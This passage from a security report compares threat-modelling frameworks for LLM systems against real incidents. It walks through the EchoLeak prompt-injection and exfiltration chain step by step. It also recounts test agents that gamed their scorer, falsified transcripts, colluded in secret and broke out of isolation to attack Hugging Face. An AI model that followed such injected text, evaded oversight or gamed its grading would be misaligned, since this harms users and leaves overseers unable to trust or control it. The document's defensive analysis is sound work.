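*OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) applies MAESTRO's seven layers to OpenClaw's source code and lists 39 threats and one cross-layer chain. It gives each threat a severity rating and proposed countermeasures, and for most threats it also identifies the relevant code. The table compares this analysis with MATRA's on five problems.

| Problem | MATRA, starting from assets | MAESTRO, starting from layers |
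|---|---|---|
| A customer's e-mail leaks other customers' records | A full path, with controls for several exits | Prompt injection and tool misuse, but not leaks through link previews |
| A manipulated model weakens its own security settings | A scenario with high impact | No direct entry |
| A website guesses the gateway password | No path | A close match, guessing of gateway tokens, with medium severity |
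| Somebody publishes a malicious skill | No such attacker among the four sources of harm | Entries in layers 2 and 7 |
| The model makes a wrong change to the database | A full path, with no attacker | No entry |

Huang published his analysis six days before Oasis Security disclosed the flaw behind the password attack. Because layer 4 covers infrastructure, he examined the gateway and considered the right kind of attack. But he listed limits on failed logins as a countermeasure, and those limits did not apply to connections from the same computer. He also treated accepting only local connections as a protection, although neither gateway takeover had to overcome it. The layers led him to the right component, but he would have had to test the login limits to find the flaw.

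Log files are a similar case. Huang's layer 5 includes an attacker who edits logs to hide his actions. The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026) describes a flaw, fixed a week before Huang's analysis appeared, that let outsiders write to the logs of a gateway exposed to the internet. OpenClaw reads its own logs when solving problems, so hostile text in them could act as a prompt injection, a risk that an analyst who thought of logs only as evidence could miss.

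Starting from layers makes it harder to decide what to fix first. Huang rates eleven of his 39 threats as critical and another twelve as high, but doesn't say how much harm any of them would do to a particular user. He also splits the problem of malicious skills between two layers, rating skills that contain harmful code as critical in layer 2 and a poisoned skill registry as medium in layer 7. One of his countermeasures is a scanner that looks for dangerous code, but the fake Yahoo Finance skill contained a plain-language request to install a program from elsewhere.

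Basing the analysis on assets makes priorities clearer, but it can hide harm that passes through something of little value in itself. For example, MATRA rates a poisoned memory as moderate, yet false bank account details in the memory of the finance manager's assistant could lead to a large payment to a fraudster. An analyst would have to treat the memory both as an asset and as a step towards that payment.

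The 470 advisories give some idea of what each starting point might miss. Suwansathit and colleagues place 121 of them (25.7%) in the gateway and 119 (25.3%) in the connections to messaging apps. Only 11 (2.3%) concern the text that the model reads, where MATRA's deliberate attacks begin. Many of the others describe conventional vulnerabilities. One fits STRIDE's spoofing category, because OpenClaw let users list trusted Telegram contacts by username and a stranger could claim a username that a contact had given up.

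These percentages count flaws in the code and are a poor measure of risk. Prompt injection can succeed even when the code has no flaw, so advisories probably understate it. More recent findings still point to ordinary programming errors. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's own announcement, the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, none of them critical. Recurring causes included permissions that did not carry over between steps and differences between what OpenClaw checked and what it then did.

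The advisories could provide the independent list needed for a fair comparison of these methods, if the analysts worked from OpenClaw's code as it stood at the end of January 2026 and had not followed the news about it. The comparison could also include the approach in OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, which combines MITRE's catalogue with data-flow diagrams.

In the meantime, analysts can easily correct MATRA's blind spot at the gateway by adding a second branch under each harm for attacks that bypass the model, such as stealing the login token or guessing the password. The attack tree for the acquisition memo had such a branch from the start, for an intruder who logs in as an administrator.

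## A company's e-mail and reporting system: three methods tried by practitioners

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three AI-specific methods to a real company's system for turning customers' e-mails into market reports, whereas Van hamme and colleagues had to invent a business for their analysis of OpenClaw. Díaz Ferreyra's team, from Hamburg University of Technology and the German company Creatum, published its study in July 2026. They don't name the company, which is presumably Creatum. The researchers did the threat modelling themselves, and seven of the company's developers then read a report on the results and rated the methods.

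The system reads e-mails and PDF attachments, registers customers, writes a tailored report for each one and displays dashboards. Its data-flow diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. STRIDE's standard mapping gives 166 pairings of a diagram element with a threat category, compared with 67 for the finance manager's assistant. Three of the processes use a language model through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service.

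The analysis covered only the parts of the system closest to the model, which were four processes and the 11 flows into and out of them. The processes read PDFs, handle validated e-mails, prepare customer records and write the reports. The diagram marks only three processes as using a model. As with the finance manager's assistant, outsiders can supply text that a model reads. For example, a customer could hide an instruction in a PDF, asking for a competitor's figures to appear in his own report.

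### From 337 search results to three methods

In June 2025, the researchers searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and got 337 results. They cut these to 137 by reading titles and abstracts, and to 8 by reading the full texts. They kept papers that were in English, had appeared at an established venue, described a method based on a system's architecture, and considered threats relevant to generative AI.

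The study did not test MAESTRO, which was unlikely to qualify because Huang had introduced it on a blog only four months before the search. The three chosen methods all date from 2024, before most methods for agents existed.

The researchers wanted methods that were designed for generative AI and had been used in a case study. They found only two, so they relaxed the second condition to add a third. According to the study's text, the added method was ADMIn, but the study's table lists a case study for ADMIn and only a proof of concept for the AI-as-a-Service framework.

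### How the three methods work

Security researchers at Ericsson created the first of the three methods, in *Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework* (2024), for future 6G mobile networks that would offer AI to their customers. The analyst draws a data-flow diagram and sorts the assets into data, models, environment and processes. For each group, the framework lists threats based on STRIDE and countermeasures against them. It also includes well-known attacks on machine learning, such as copying a model or working out what was in its training data.

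*ADMIn* (Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, 2024), short for "attacks on dataset, model and input", starts from a standard diagram of how developers build AI software, from collecting data to deployment. The analyst removes any steps the team didn't take, adds any that are missing, and then checks each step against a list of attacks. The attacks on data are theft and poisoning. Those on the model include altering or copying it, and those on inputs include prompt injection and flooding the system with requests. As an optional last step, the analyst relates the threats to STRIDE.

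Kumar and colleagues tried ADMIn on an app that identifies New Zealand's plants and animals from photos, and on software that detects potholes. Both accept only images, so the researchers ruled out prompt injection. Neither case study therefore tested the part of ADMIn most relevant to a language model.

ThreatFinderAI is the only one of the three with its own software. Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, divide the work into seven steps:

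1. Choose the most important asset and what to protect about it, such as the confidentiality of customer data.
2. Draw the system, using a library of 72 symbols for AI assets such as prompts and trained models.
3. Let the program extract the assets from the drawing.
4. Let the program look up threats to those assets in an "attack graph".
5. Review the suggestions and keep the relevant ones.
6. Choose countermeasures, which the program also suggests.
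7. Estimate the financial risk that remains.

The attack graph combines three catalogues: MITRE ATLAS, OWASP's AI Exchange and a report by ENISA. It links each threat to a type of asset and a stage in the system's life. The graph works more like an index than an attack tree, which shows how one step leads to another. For instance, if the drawing includes training data from an untrusted source, the program can suggest data poisoning as a threat.

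Von der Assen and colleagues tried the tool at a law firm that was considering a language model for writing objection letters. The main concern was the confidentiality of customer data. The tool suggested six threats to that data, and the architect using it filtered out those that arise during model development. The remaining three were leaks through the prompt, leaks through the model's output and theft from the customer database.

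Prompt injection wasn't among them, although the model would read case files from an outside supplier. The architect had set those files aside because their confidentiality wasn't critical to the firm. But a file that isn't worth stealing can still contain hostile instructions, so an analyst who chooses one key asset at the start can miss the route an attacker would use.

The financial estimates should also be treated with caution. The firm expected data leaks to make it lose customers between zero and five times in ten years, at a cost of 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each time. Multiplying the midpoints gives 2.5 × 300,000 = 750,000 francs, but the program's middle estimate was about 1.8 million, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

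### Four categories out of nine

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared the three sets of findings with the 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications. The table shows where in the system each method placed a threat from each category.

| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Not found | 4 processes | 4 processes |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | 4 processes | 3 outgoing flows | 4 processes, 3 outgoing flows |
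| 3. Supply chain vulnerabilities | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 4. Data and model poisoning | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 5 incoming flows, 3 outgoing flows |
| 5. Improper output handling | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 6. Excessive agency | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 7. System prompt leakage | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 8. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
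| 9. Misinformation | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 10. Unbounded consumption | 2 processes | 2 processes | 2 processes |

All three methods found information disclosure, poisoning and unbounded consumption. In the last of these, an attacker might send oversized PDFs to use up the model's capacity. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI also found prompt injection. The AI-as-a-Service framework covered three of the nine applicable categories (33%), and the other two methods covered four each (44%).

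ThreatFinderAI, whose support the study describes as the broadest, covered the same categories as ADMIn. It leads because it placed threats at 21 points in the diagram, compared with 18 for ADMIn and 15 for the AI-as-a-Service framework. The extra entries aren't necessarily separate problems, since one hostile PDF could affect several processes and flows.

Even the framework's failure to find prompt injection is partly due to how attacks are labelled. Its list includes evasion attacks, which the study defines as manipulating outside inputs to change a model's behaviour or bypass the intended processing. Hidden instructions in a PDF would fit that definition, but the researchers counted only clear matches. With a looser rule, all three methods would have covered the same four categories. However, evasion usually means something like rewording spam to get it past a filter, so an analyst who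 sees the label might not think of hidden instructions.

### Data poisoning as tampering

The researchers were more generous about data poisoning. The AI-as-a-Service framework lists model poisoning but not data poisoning. They still gave it credit for covering the threat, because an analyst can find it through STRIDE's tampering category by considering how someone might alter the data flowing into each process.

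This works well for some attacks. If an intruder changed a customer's sales records before the model wrote a report, that would be ordinary tampering, and access controls or integrity checks could help prevent it. Kumar and colleagues call data poisoning "clearly a tampering threat". *STRIDE-AI* extends the category to statistical contamination of training data.

The fit is worse when the attacker is the legitimate source of the data, as with the hostile invoice. If a customer put false sales figures in his own PDF to distort a market report, the PDF would pass an integrity check, so the company would need to compare the figures with another source.

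### What all three methods missed

The absence of supply-chain threats is surprising because the company gets both its language model and its workflow software from Microsoft. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues attribute it to the methods' catalogues and diagrams, which have no explicit elements for third-party AI libraries or packaged software. This matters particularly for ThreatFinderAI, which looks up threats only for assets that someone has drawn.

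Excessive agency would arise here if, for example, the process that reads PDFs could also edit customer records without needing to. A hostile attachment could then do more damage. Conventional security already addresses this by giving each component only the access its job requires. A team could check for unneeded access by writing each process's permissions beside it on an ordinary data-flow diagram.

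Misinformation may be the most expensive omission for this company, because its product is market reports and a model could invent a figure without any attacker. The researchers would probably have found that risk with MATRA, which starts with harm to the business and includes accidents.

A method designed for AI can therefore still have narrow coverage. All three methods left five of the nine applicable categories empty, mainly because they focus on attacks on data, models and inputs and cover less of the surrounding software and the people who use it. The study's abstract calls traditional methods insufficient, but the researchers didn't run ordinary STRIDE on the same system, so the study can't show that the three methods did better. One company's system is also a small basis for ranking methods, and the researchers acknowledge that their interpretation may have affected how threats were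 matched to OWASP categories.

### A new edition of the yardstick

OWASP released the 2026 edition of its list shortly after the study appeared. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the new edition gave votes 75% of the weight and data from 6,639 recorded incidents the other 25%.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place on the 2025 list to third on the new one. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists supply-chain risks in fourth place, followed by data and model poisoning. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI found three of the top four risks on the 2025 list, but only two of the top four on the new one. Their findings hadn't changed, so a coverage score depends as much on the list as on the method.

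The list is also an imperfect test for agents. Help Net Security reports that OWASP limits it to models that are components of an application. Once a model has tools, memory between sessions and the ability to trigger other events, OWASP refers users to its separate Top 10 for agents. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe the company's model-based processes as agents, but each appears to have a fixed job within a larger workflow. The study is therefore better evidence about adding language models to business software than about assistants such as OpenClaw, which choose their own actions.

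### What the developers wanted

The seven developers rated each method on a six-point scale in seven areas:

- whether it identified important threats to their system
- whether it found threats specific to generative AI
- whether it found threats they would otherwise have missed
- whether it gave clear countermeasures
- how much effort regular use would take
- how well it would fit into their existing work
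- whether it covered problems involving people as well as technology

ThreatFinderAI scored highest in every area, and did particularly well on threats specific to generative AI and on effort. The AI-as-a-Service framework and ADMIn had similar scores for effort, probably because an analyst has to apply both by hand. All three methods scored lowest on problems involving people.

The developers rated the AI-as-a-Service framework above ADMIn for identifying important threats and for finding ones they would have missed, even though it had not found prompt injection, so coverage didn't determine what they found useful. Yet when asked in the survey for the three most valuable threats, they consistently named prompt injection, data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information, and one developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener".

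The researchers suggest two reasons for ADMIn's lower ratings. Much of ADMIn concerns attacks on models, which seemed less relevant to a company that doesn't develop its own, and it describes threats in less detail than the other two methods. That probably lowered its score for countermeasures too, since Kumar and colleagues left risk assessment and management for future work.

Asked in another open question what would have to change before the team could adopt a method, the developers said they wanted templates or checklists, short training sessions and clear responsibility for each task. They also wanted threats to appear in the ticketing system they already used. Nobody asked for a longer list of threats. Their answers suggest that the effort a method takes will largely decide whether a team uses it, although seven people's expectations are weak evidence of what they would do over several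 months.

The developers also rated the effort without doing the work. The researchers redrew the developers' system with ThreatFinderAI's special symbols, then had to translate the program's findings back to the original diagram. The parts of the two diagrams didn't always match one to one.

Von der Assen and colleagues had earlier asked seven people with no background in security to apply ThreatFinderAI to a platform for sharing healthcare data. Four of them, including a pharmacist, found all the relevant threats in a model made by four experts. All 44 threats the experts had identified were among the 96 in the program's graph, so the participants mainly had to recognise relevant suggestions. The study doesn't report how many irrelevant ones they kept.

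Those users were less enthusiastic than the company's developers. Their scores on a standard usability questionnaire ranged from 45 to 85 out of 100, with an average of 62. One data scientist disliked the diagram editor, and the pharmacist had trouble identifying the assets.

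## Two real incidents checked against the frameworks: EchoLeak and the Hugging Face attack

Most of the analyses so far list attacks that might happen. This section takes two well-documented attacks that worked and checks which frameworks might have described them. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers demonstrated in 2025, apparently before any criminal used it. The second case occurred in July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

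### How EchoLeak worked

Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chat messages and passing what it finds to a language model. Only employees can use it, but the mail it searches can include messages from anyone outside the company. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research arm, reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory in June (CVE-2025-32711), with a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

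Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the discoverers' account:

1. The attacker sends an e-mail whose instructions seem to be meant for the employee. Microsoft's filter for prompt injection lets it through.
2. The employee never opens it. Later they ask Copilot about, say, parental leave, and Copilot retrieves the e-mail along with internal documents. The attacker has made this more likely by covering many common topics in one long message.
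3. The model follows the instructions, picks out the most sensitive information in front of it and puts that into a web address in its answer.
4. Copilot normally removes outside links from answers, but its filter misses one way of writing them.
5. The address is that of an image, so the employee's browser requests it without a click. The browser loads images only from approved sites, but one of those is a Microsoft service that passes the request on to the attacker.
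6. The e-mail also forbids any mention of itself, so the answer gives no hint of where the instructions came from.

Microsoft's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), describes the flaw as "AI command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Information disclosure is one of STRIDE's six categories, but STRIDE leaves out the mechanism, command injection.

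### The steps and the chain

EchoLeak closely resembles the hostile invoice, so it is a good check on the STRIDE table and the MAESTRO analysis of the finance manager's assistant. The table below also uses entries from Huang's original lists where the MAESTRO analysis had no suitable entry.

| Step | STRIDE | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|
| The e-mail passes the injection filter | No good fit. The sender and the text are genuine | Evasion of security AI agents (layer 6), if a filter counts as an agent |
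| Copilot retrieves it beside internal files | No category, though an extra trust boundary in front of the model would mark the spot | Compromised retrieval pipeline (layer 2) |
| The model follows it | Elevation of privilege, in part | Prompt injection (layer 1, from the later playbook) |
| The answer carries data past the link filter | Information disclosure | Data leakage, a general cross-layer type |
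| The browser sends the data out | Information disclosure | Integration risks (layer 7), loosely |
| The answer hides its source | Repudiation, in part | Repudiation (layer 7), in part |

MAESTRO does better on the first three steps. Layer 6 was unexpectedly relevant because Microsoft ran an AI mail filter, and the attack began by evading it. Without such a filter, the layer seemed to add little for the e-mail assistant. Neither method has much of an advantage on the last three steps.

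Neither describes the whole chain. The cross-layer row in the MAESTRO analysis comes closest, but it ends with the assistant sending an e-mail. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that Copilot couldn't send e-mail on its own. The data left through the answer on the employee's screen.

In the diagram of the e-mail assistant, the arrow for answers ends at the manager. She is entitled to see the files, so both analyses treat that arrow as harmless. An analyst would have to know that browsers fetch images automatically, and then draw another arrow from the manager's screen to the internet. An attack tree gives the analyst more reason to draw it, because building the tree requires listing every way for the data to get out. Van hamme and colleagues' tree for OpenClaw has a branch of this kind, although they drew it after EchoLeak was public.

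Aim Labs found a way to get the data out in much the same way. Its first version of the attack required the employee to click a link, and another required the employee to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site. The team kept looking until it found a route that required neither.

### Four green ticks

*Vier grüne Häkchen, trotzdem gehackt* ("Four green ticks, hacked anyway"), a talk Schneider gave on 24 September 2026, uses EchoLeak to argue that defenders check components one at a time while attackers think in chains. Schneider says every component had passed its security review, and the attack lay in the path between them.

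He divides an agent system into five zones: input, planning, tool execution, memory and communication between agents. The analyst uses OWASP's Top 10 for agents to decide what to look for in each zone, then follows paths across the zones, builds an attack tree, looks for single points of failure, and adds and tests controls. The combination is sensible because the zones and the OWASP list help the analyst find possible attacks, and the tree shows how they connect.

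EchoLeak is an imperfect example for Schneider's argument because some of the components were faulty. The link filter failed to recognise a standard way of writing a link, and an approved service would fetch an address the attacker chose. A tester could have found the filter's fault by checking it alone against the full rules of the formatting language. Ravia describes the chain as a mixture of traditional and AI vulnerabilities. The hostile invoice supports Schneider's point better because every part works as designed. His five zones also have no obvious place for the browser, although he recommends inspecting outgoing traffic.

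Schneider's distinction between two kinds of control is more helpful. The system's design enforces some controls, such as limiting an agent's tools to those a task requires. Others are instructions in the prompt, which he thinks only sound reassuring. Reddy and Gujral propose both kinds. They would wrap outside text in tags and tell the model not to obey it, but the model may obey it anyway. They would also control access according to where text came from, which could stop Copilot from using a stranger's e-mail and confidential files in the same answer. They acknowledge that restricting outside content makes the assistant less useful.

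### Microsoft had expected most of this

Copilot's defences show that its designers had already thought of hostile instructions in e-mail and of links that carry data out. The restriction on images is a common browser protection and may not have been aimed at this threat, but it was still an obstacle to the attack. A longer list of threats would therefore have added little. Microsoft had difficulty with the last of the four questions, whether the team had done the job well enough.

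Several imperfect defences can look stronger together than they are. If the injection filter, the link filter and the image restriction each stopped 90% of attempts and failed independently, only one attempt in 1,000 would get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But Aim Labs worked on one defence at a time until it had a way around each, rather than sending attempts at random, and a message built that way could keep working until Microsoft changed something.

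### An attack with no outside attacker

ExploitGym tests whether an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In July 2026, OpenAI was running it in an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet starting on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

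METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of the agents' behaviour. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

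Many of these agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. They looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions. METR's team read the evidence largely with the help of AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, so the motive is less certain than the fact of the attack. In Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

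According to both accounts, no outsider planted an instruction or took over a model. The agents influenced one another, and OpenAI counts their messages among the causes, but the agents sending them were working on the same test.

Hugging Face was in a different position because, to it, the agents were outside intruders, which conventional threat modelling has always covered. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it knew an AI agent system was responsible but not which model was behind it. The gap was in the threat model of the company running the agents.

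### Which methods list the agent as a source of threat

Several methods have a name for an agent that causes harm without an attacker. Fewer give the analyst a way to examine one.

| Method | Name or nearest entry | Help with the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO, original version | Goal misalignment, collusion, and privilege escalation by an agent | The first step is to define each agent's goals, but no later step tests how it might pursue them |
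| MAESTRO playbook | Autonomy, as something that amplifies threats, and compromised agents | Questions at each layer, but a compromised agent implies that somebody compromised it |
| OWASP's lists for agents | Rogue agents, deceptive behaviour | Little. They are catalogues |
| Bishop Fox's guide | The agent as an insider threat | Actors and trust boundaries |
| MATRA | Accidents, including model error | A rating and a tree, but for mistakes and not for evading controls |
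| Aviv and colleagues' scheme for AP2 | None. Only people can be actors | An agent is a place where an attack takes effect |
| STRIDE | None | The analyst can draw the agent as an outside party |

Most of the relevant threats in the original MAESTRO originate with a person. Huang describes agents designed to avoid detection and attackers who manipulate an agent's goals. The clearest exception is privilege escalation, a cross-layer threat that he attributes to "an agent or attacker". He also says older methods miss collusion between agents, but none of his own 50 entries covers it.

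Aviv and colleagues' scheme would be particularly hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack. It worked well for payments because it required the analyst to identify who stood to gain. Here, the analyst would have to leave the actor blank or name OpenAI's own staff, who did not want the attack to happen.

### The conventional insider

In conventional security, an insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it. The analyst asks what the person can reach, what they might gain and who would notice. These questions and the usual controls also apply to an agent. OpenAI's report says least privilege, isolation and strong authentication remain as vital as ever.

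The data-flow diagram can accommodate agents of this kind if the analyst draws each one as an outside party instead of a process. Trust boundaries then appear between each agent and every service it uses, and between the agents themselves. The boundaries between agents prompt the analyst to ask whether the agents could communicate through something they share.

STRIDE's mapping also applies repudiation to outside parties, so she would ask whether an agent could falsify the record of what it did. METR found that agents had researched ways to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some falsification, all of it small-scale.

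The comparison with human insiders is weaker on motive. A dishonest employee usually wants money or revenge, whereas these agents were trying to get a passing score. An analyst could still put "pass a test that can't be passed honestly" at the top of an attack tree. The three approaches METR identifies in the agents' main projects would make natural branches: replacing the software they were meant to attack, tampering with the records, and tampering with the grading. Breaking into another company to learn about the grading is several steps further down the tree and much harder to anticipate.

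Companies also guard against insiders by requiring two people for a sensitive action. That works because a colleague usually has different interests and something to lose. Agents running the same test can have the same interests, and METR describes some that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A second agent is therefore a weaker check than a second employee, especially if it runs on the same model.

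### Seven layers out of seven

On 13 August, MAESTRO's inventor, Huang, applied the framework to the Hugging Face attack in *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents* (2026). He compares the attack with three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. In those, the evaluation prompt said that Anthropic's models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

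Huang finds that both companies' incidents involved all seven layers, even though their causes were nearly opposite. OpenAI's agents worked their way past a barrier, while Anthropic's were wrongly told that one existed. He usefully concludes from this difference that better infrastructure would have prevented Anthropic's incidents but would only contain the behaviour behind OpenAI's. He couldn't have reached that conclusion just by seeing which layers were marked, because all of them were marked in both cases. Huang acknowledges this and tells readers to look at the contents of each cell.

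He also argues that the threats lie in the "seams" between layers, and discusses three of these seams. That is a better use of MAESTRO, and his example of a false statement in the prompt combined with a real network connection is convincing. But he chose the three seams knowing how the attacks had gone. An analyst working beforehand would have had to pick them out from all the possible pairs of layers.

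Huang's analysis also predates some of the evidence. He wrote that OpenAI's agents were trying to get the answer key, which METR's findings make doubtful. He also wrote that neither company's evaluation monitoring had detected anything. OpenAI's report, published 13 days after his analysis, describes a security alert on 27 June that staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. Huang's advice to keep monitoring switched on is still sound, but it would not have been enough, because somebody also has to act on the alert.

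### Naming the attack afterwards

Fitting a framework to a known incident is easy because the classification is done in hindsight and the categories are broad. Ravia places EchoLeak under three entries in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications. Reddy and Gujral analyse the attack step by step using the 2023 edition and assign it to at least five. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026), a taxonomy of deception through agents' memory, also uses EchoLeak as a case study, even though the hostile text was in a mailbox and the attack did not need the assistant to remember anything.

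A precise name for a flaw can still help developers defend against the next attack. Ravia compares EchoLeak with buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Engineers built an effective defence against one type, the stack overflow, once they treated it as a separate problem. Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. The term is narrower than "prompt injection" and specifies what developers need to block.

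A harder test is whether anyone had published the attack path beforehand. EchoLeak's general pattern was already well known. Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and says the danger arises whenever a system combines private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. This casts doubt on Reddy and Gujral's statement that such attacks had been largely theoretical. An analyst who knew the earlier cases could have predicted that Copilot was at risk, though probably not the particular route the attack took through its filters.

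MAESTRO could have done the same. Huang published it in February 2025, after Aim Labs had reported EchoLeak to Microsoft but four months before EchoLeak became public. However, his original lists left out indirect prompt injection, the central step in the attack, so the best match in the MAESTRO column of the table above comes from the later playbook.

The individual risks behind the Hugging Face attack were already publicly known. Huang had named collusion and misaligned goals 17 months earlier, and researchers had studied for about a decade how AI systems find unintended ways to score well. OpenAI's network controls were meant to prevent unauthorised connections. No published threat model seems to have combined these risks into an attack path from a failed test to another company's servers.

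OpenAI had more specific evidence than any framework could offer, because its agents had begun leaving each other messages in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response, "with the benefit of hindsight". That qualification is partly fair, since it is much easier to see which signs mattered once the outcome is known, but the June alert had already reached people who could have stopped the run.

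Huang came closest to a successful prediction when he listed guessing OpenClaw's gateway tokens as a threat, shortly before Oasis Security disclosed its password-guessing attack. But he listed 39 threats, and a list that long has a good chance of matching some later flaw.
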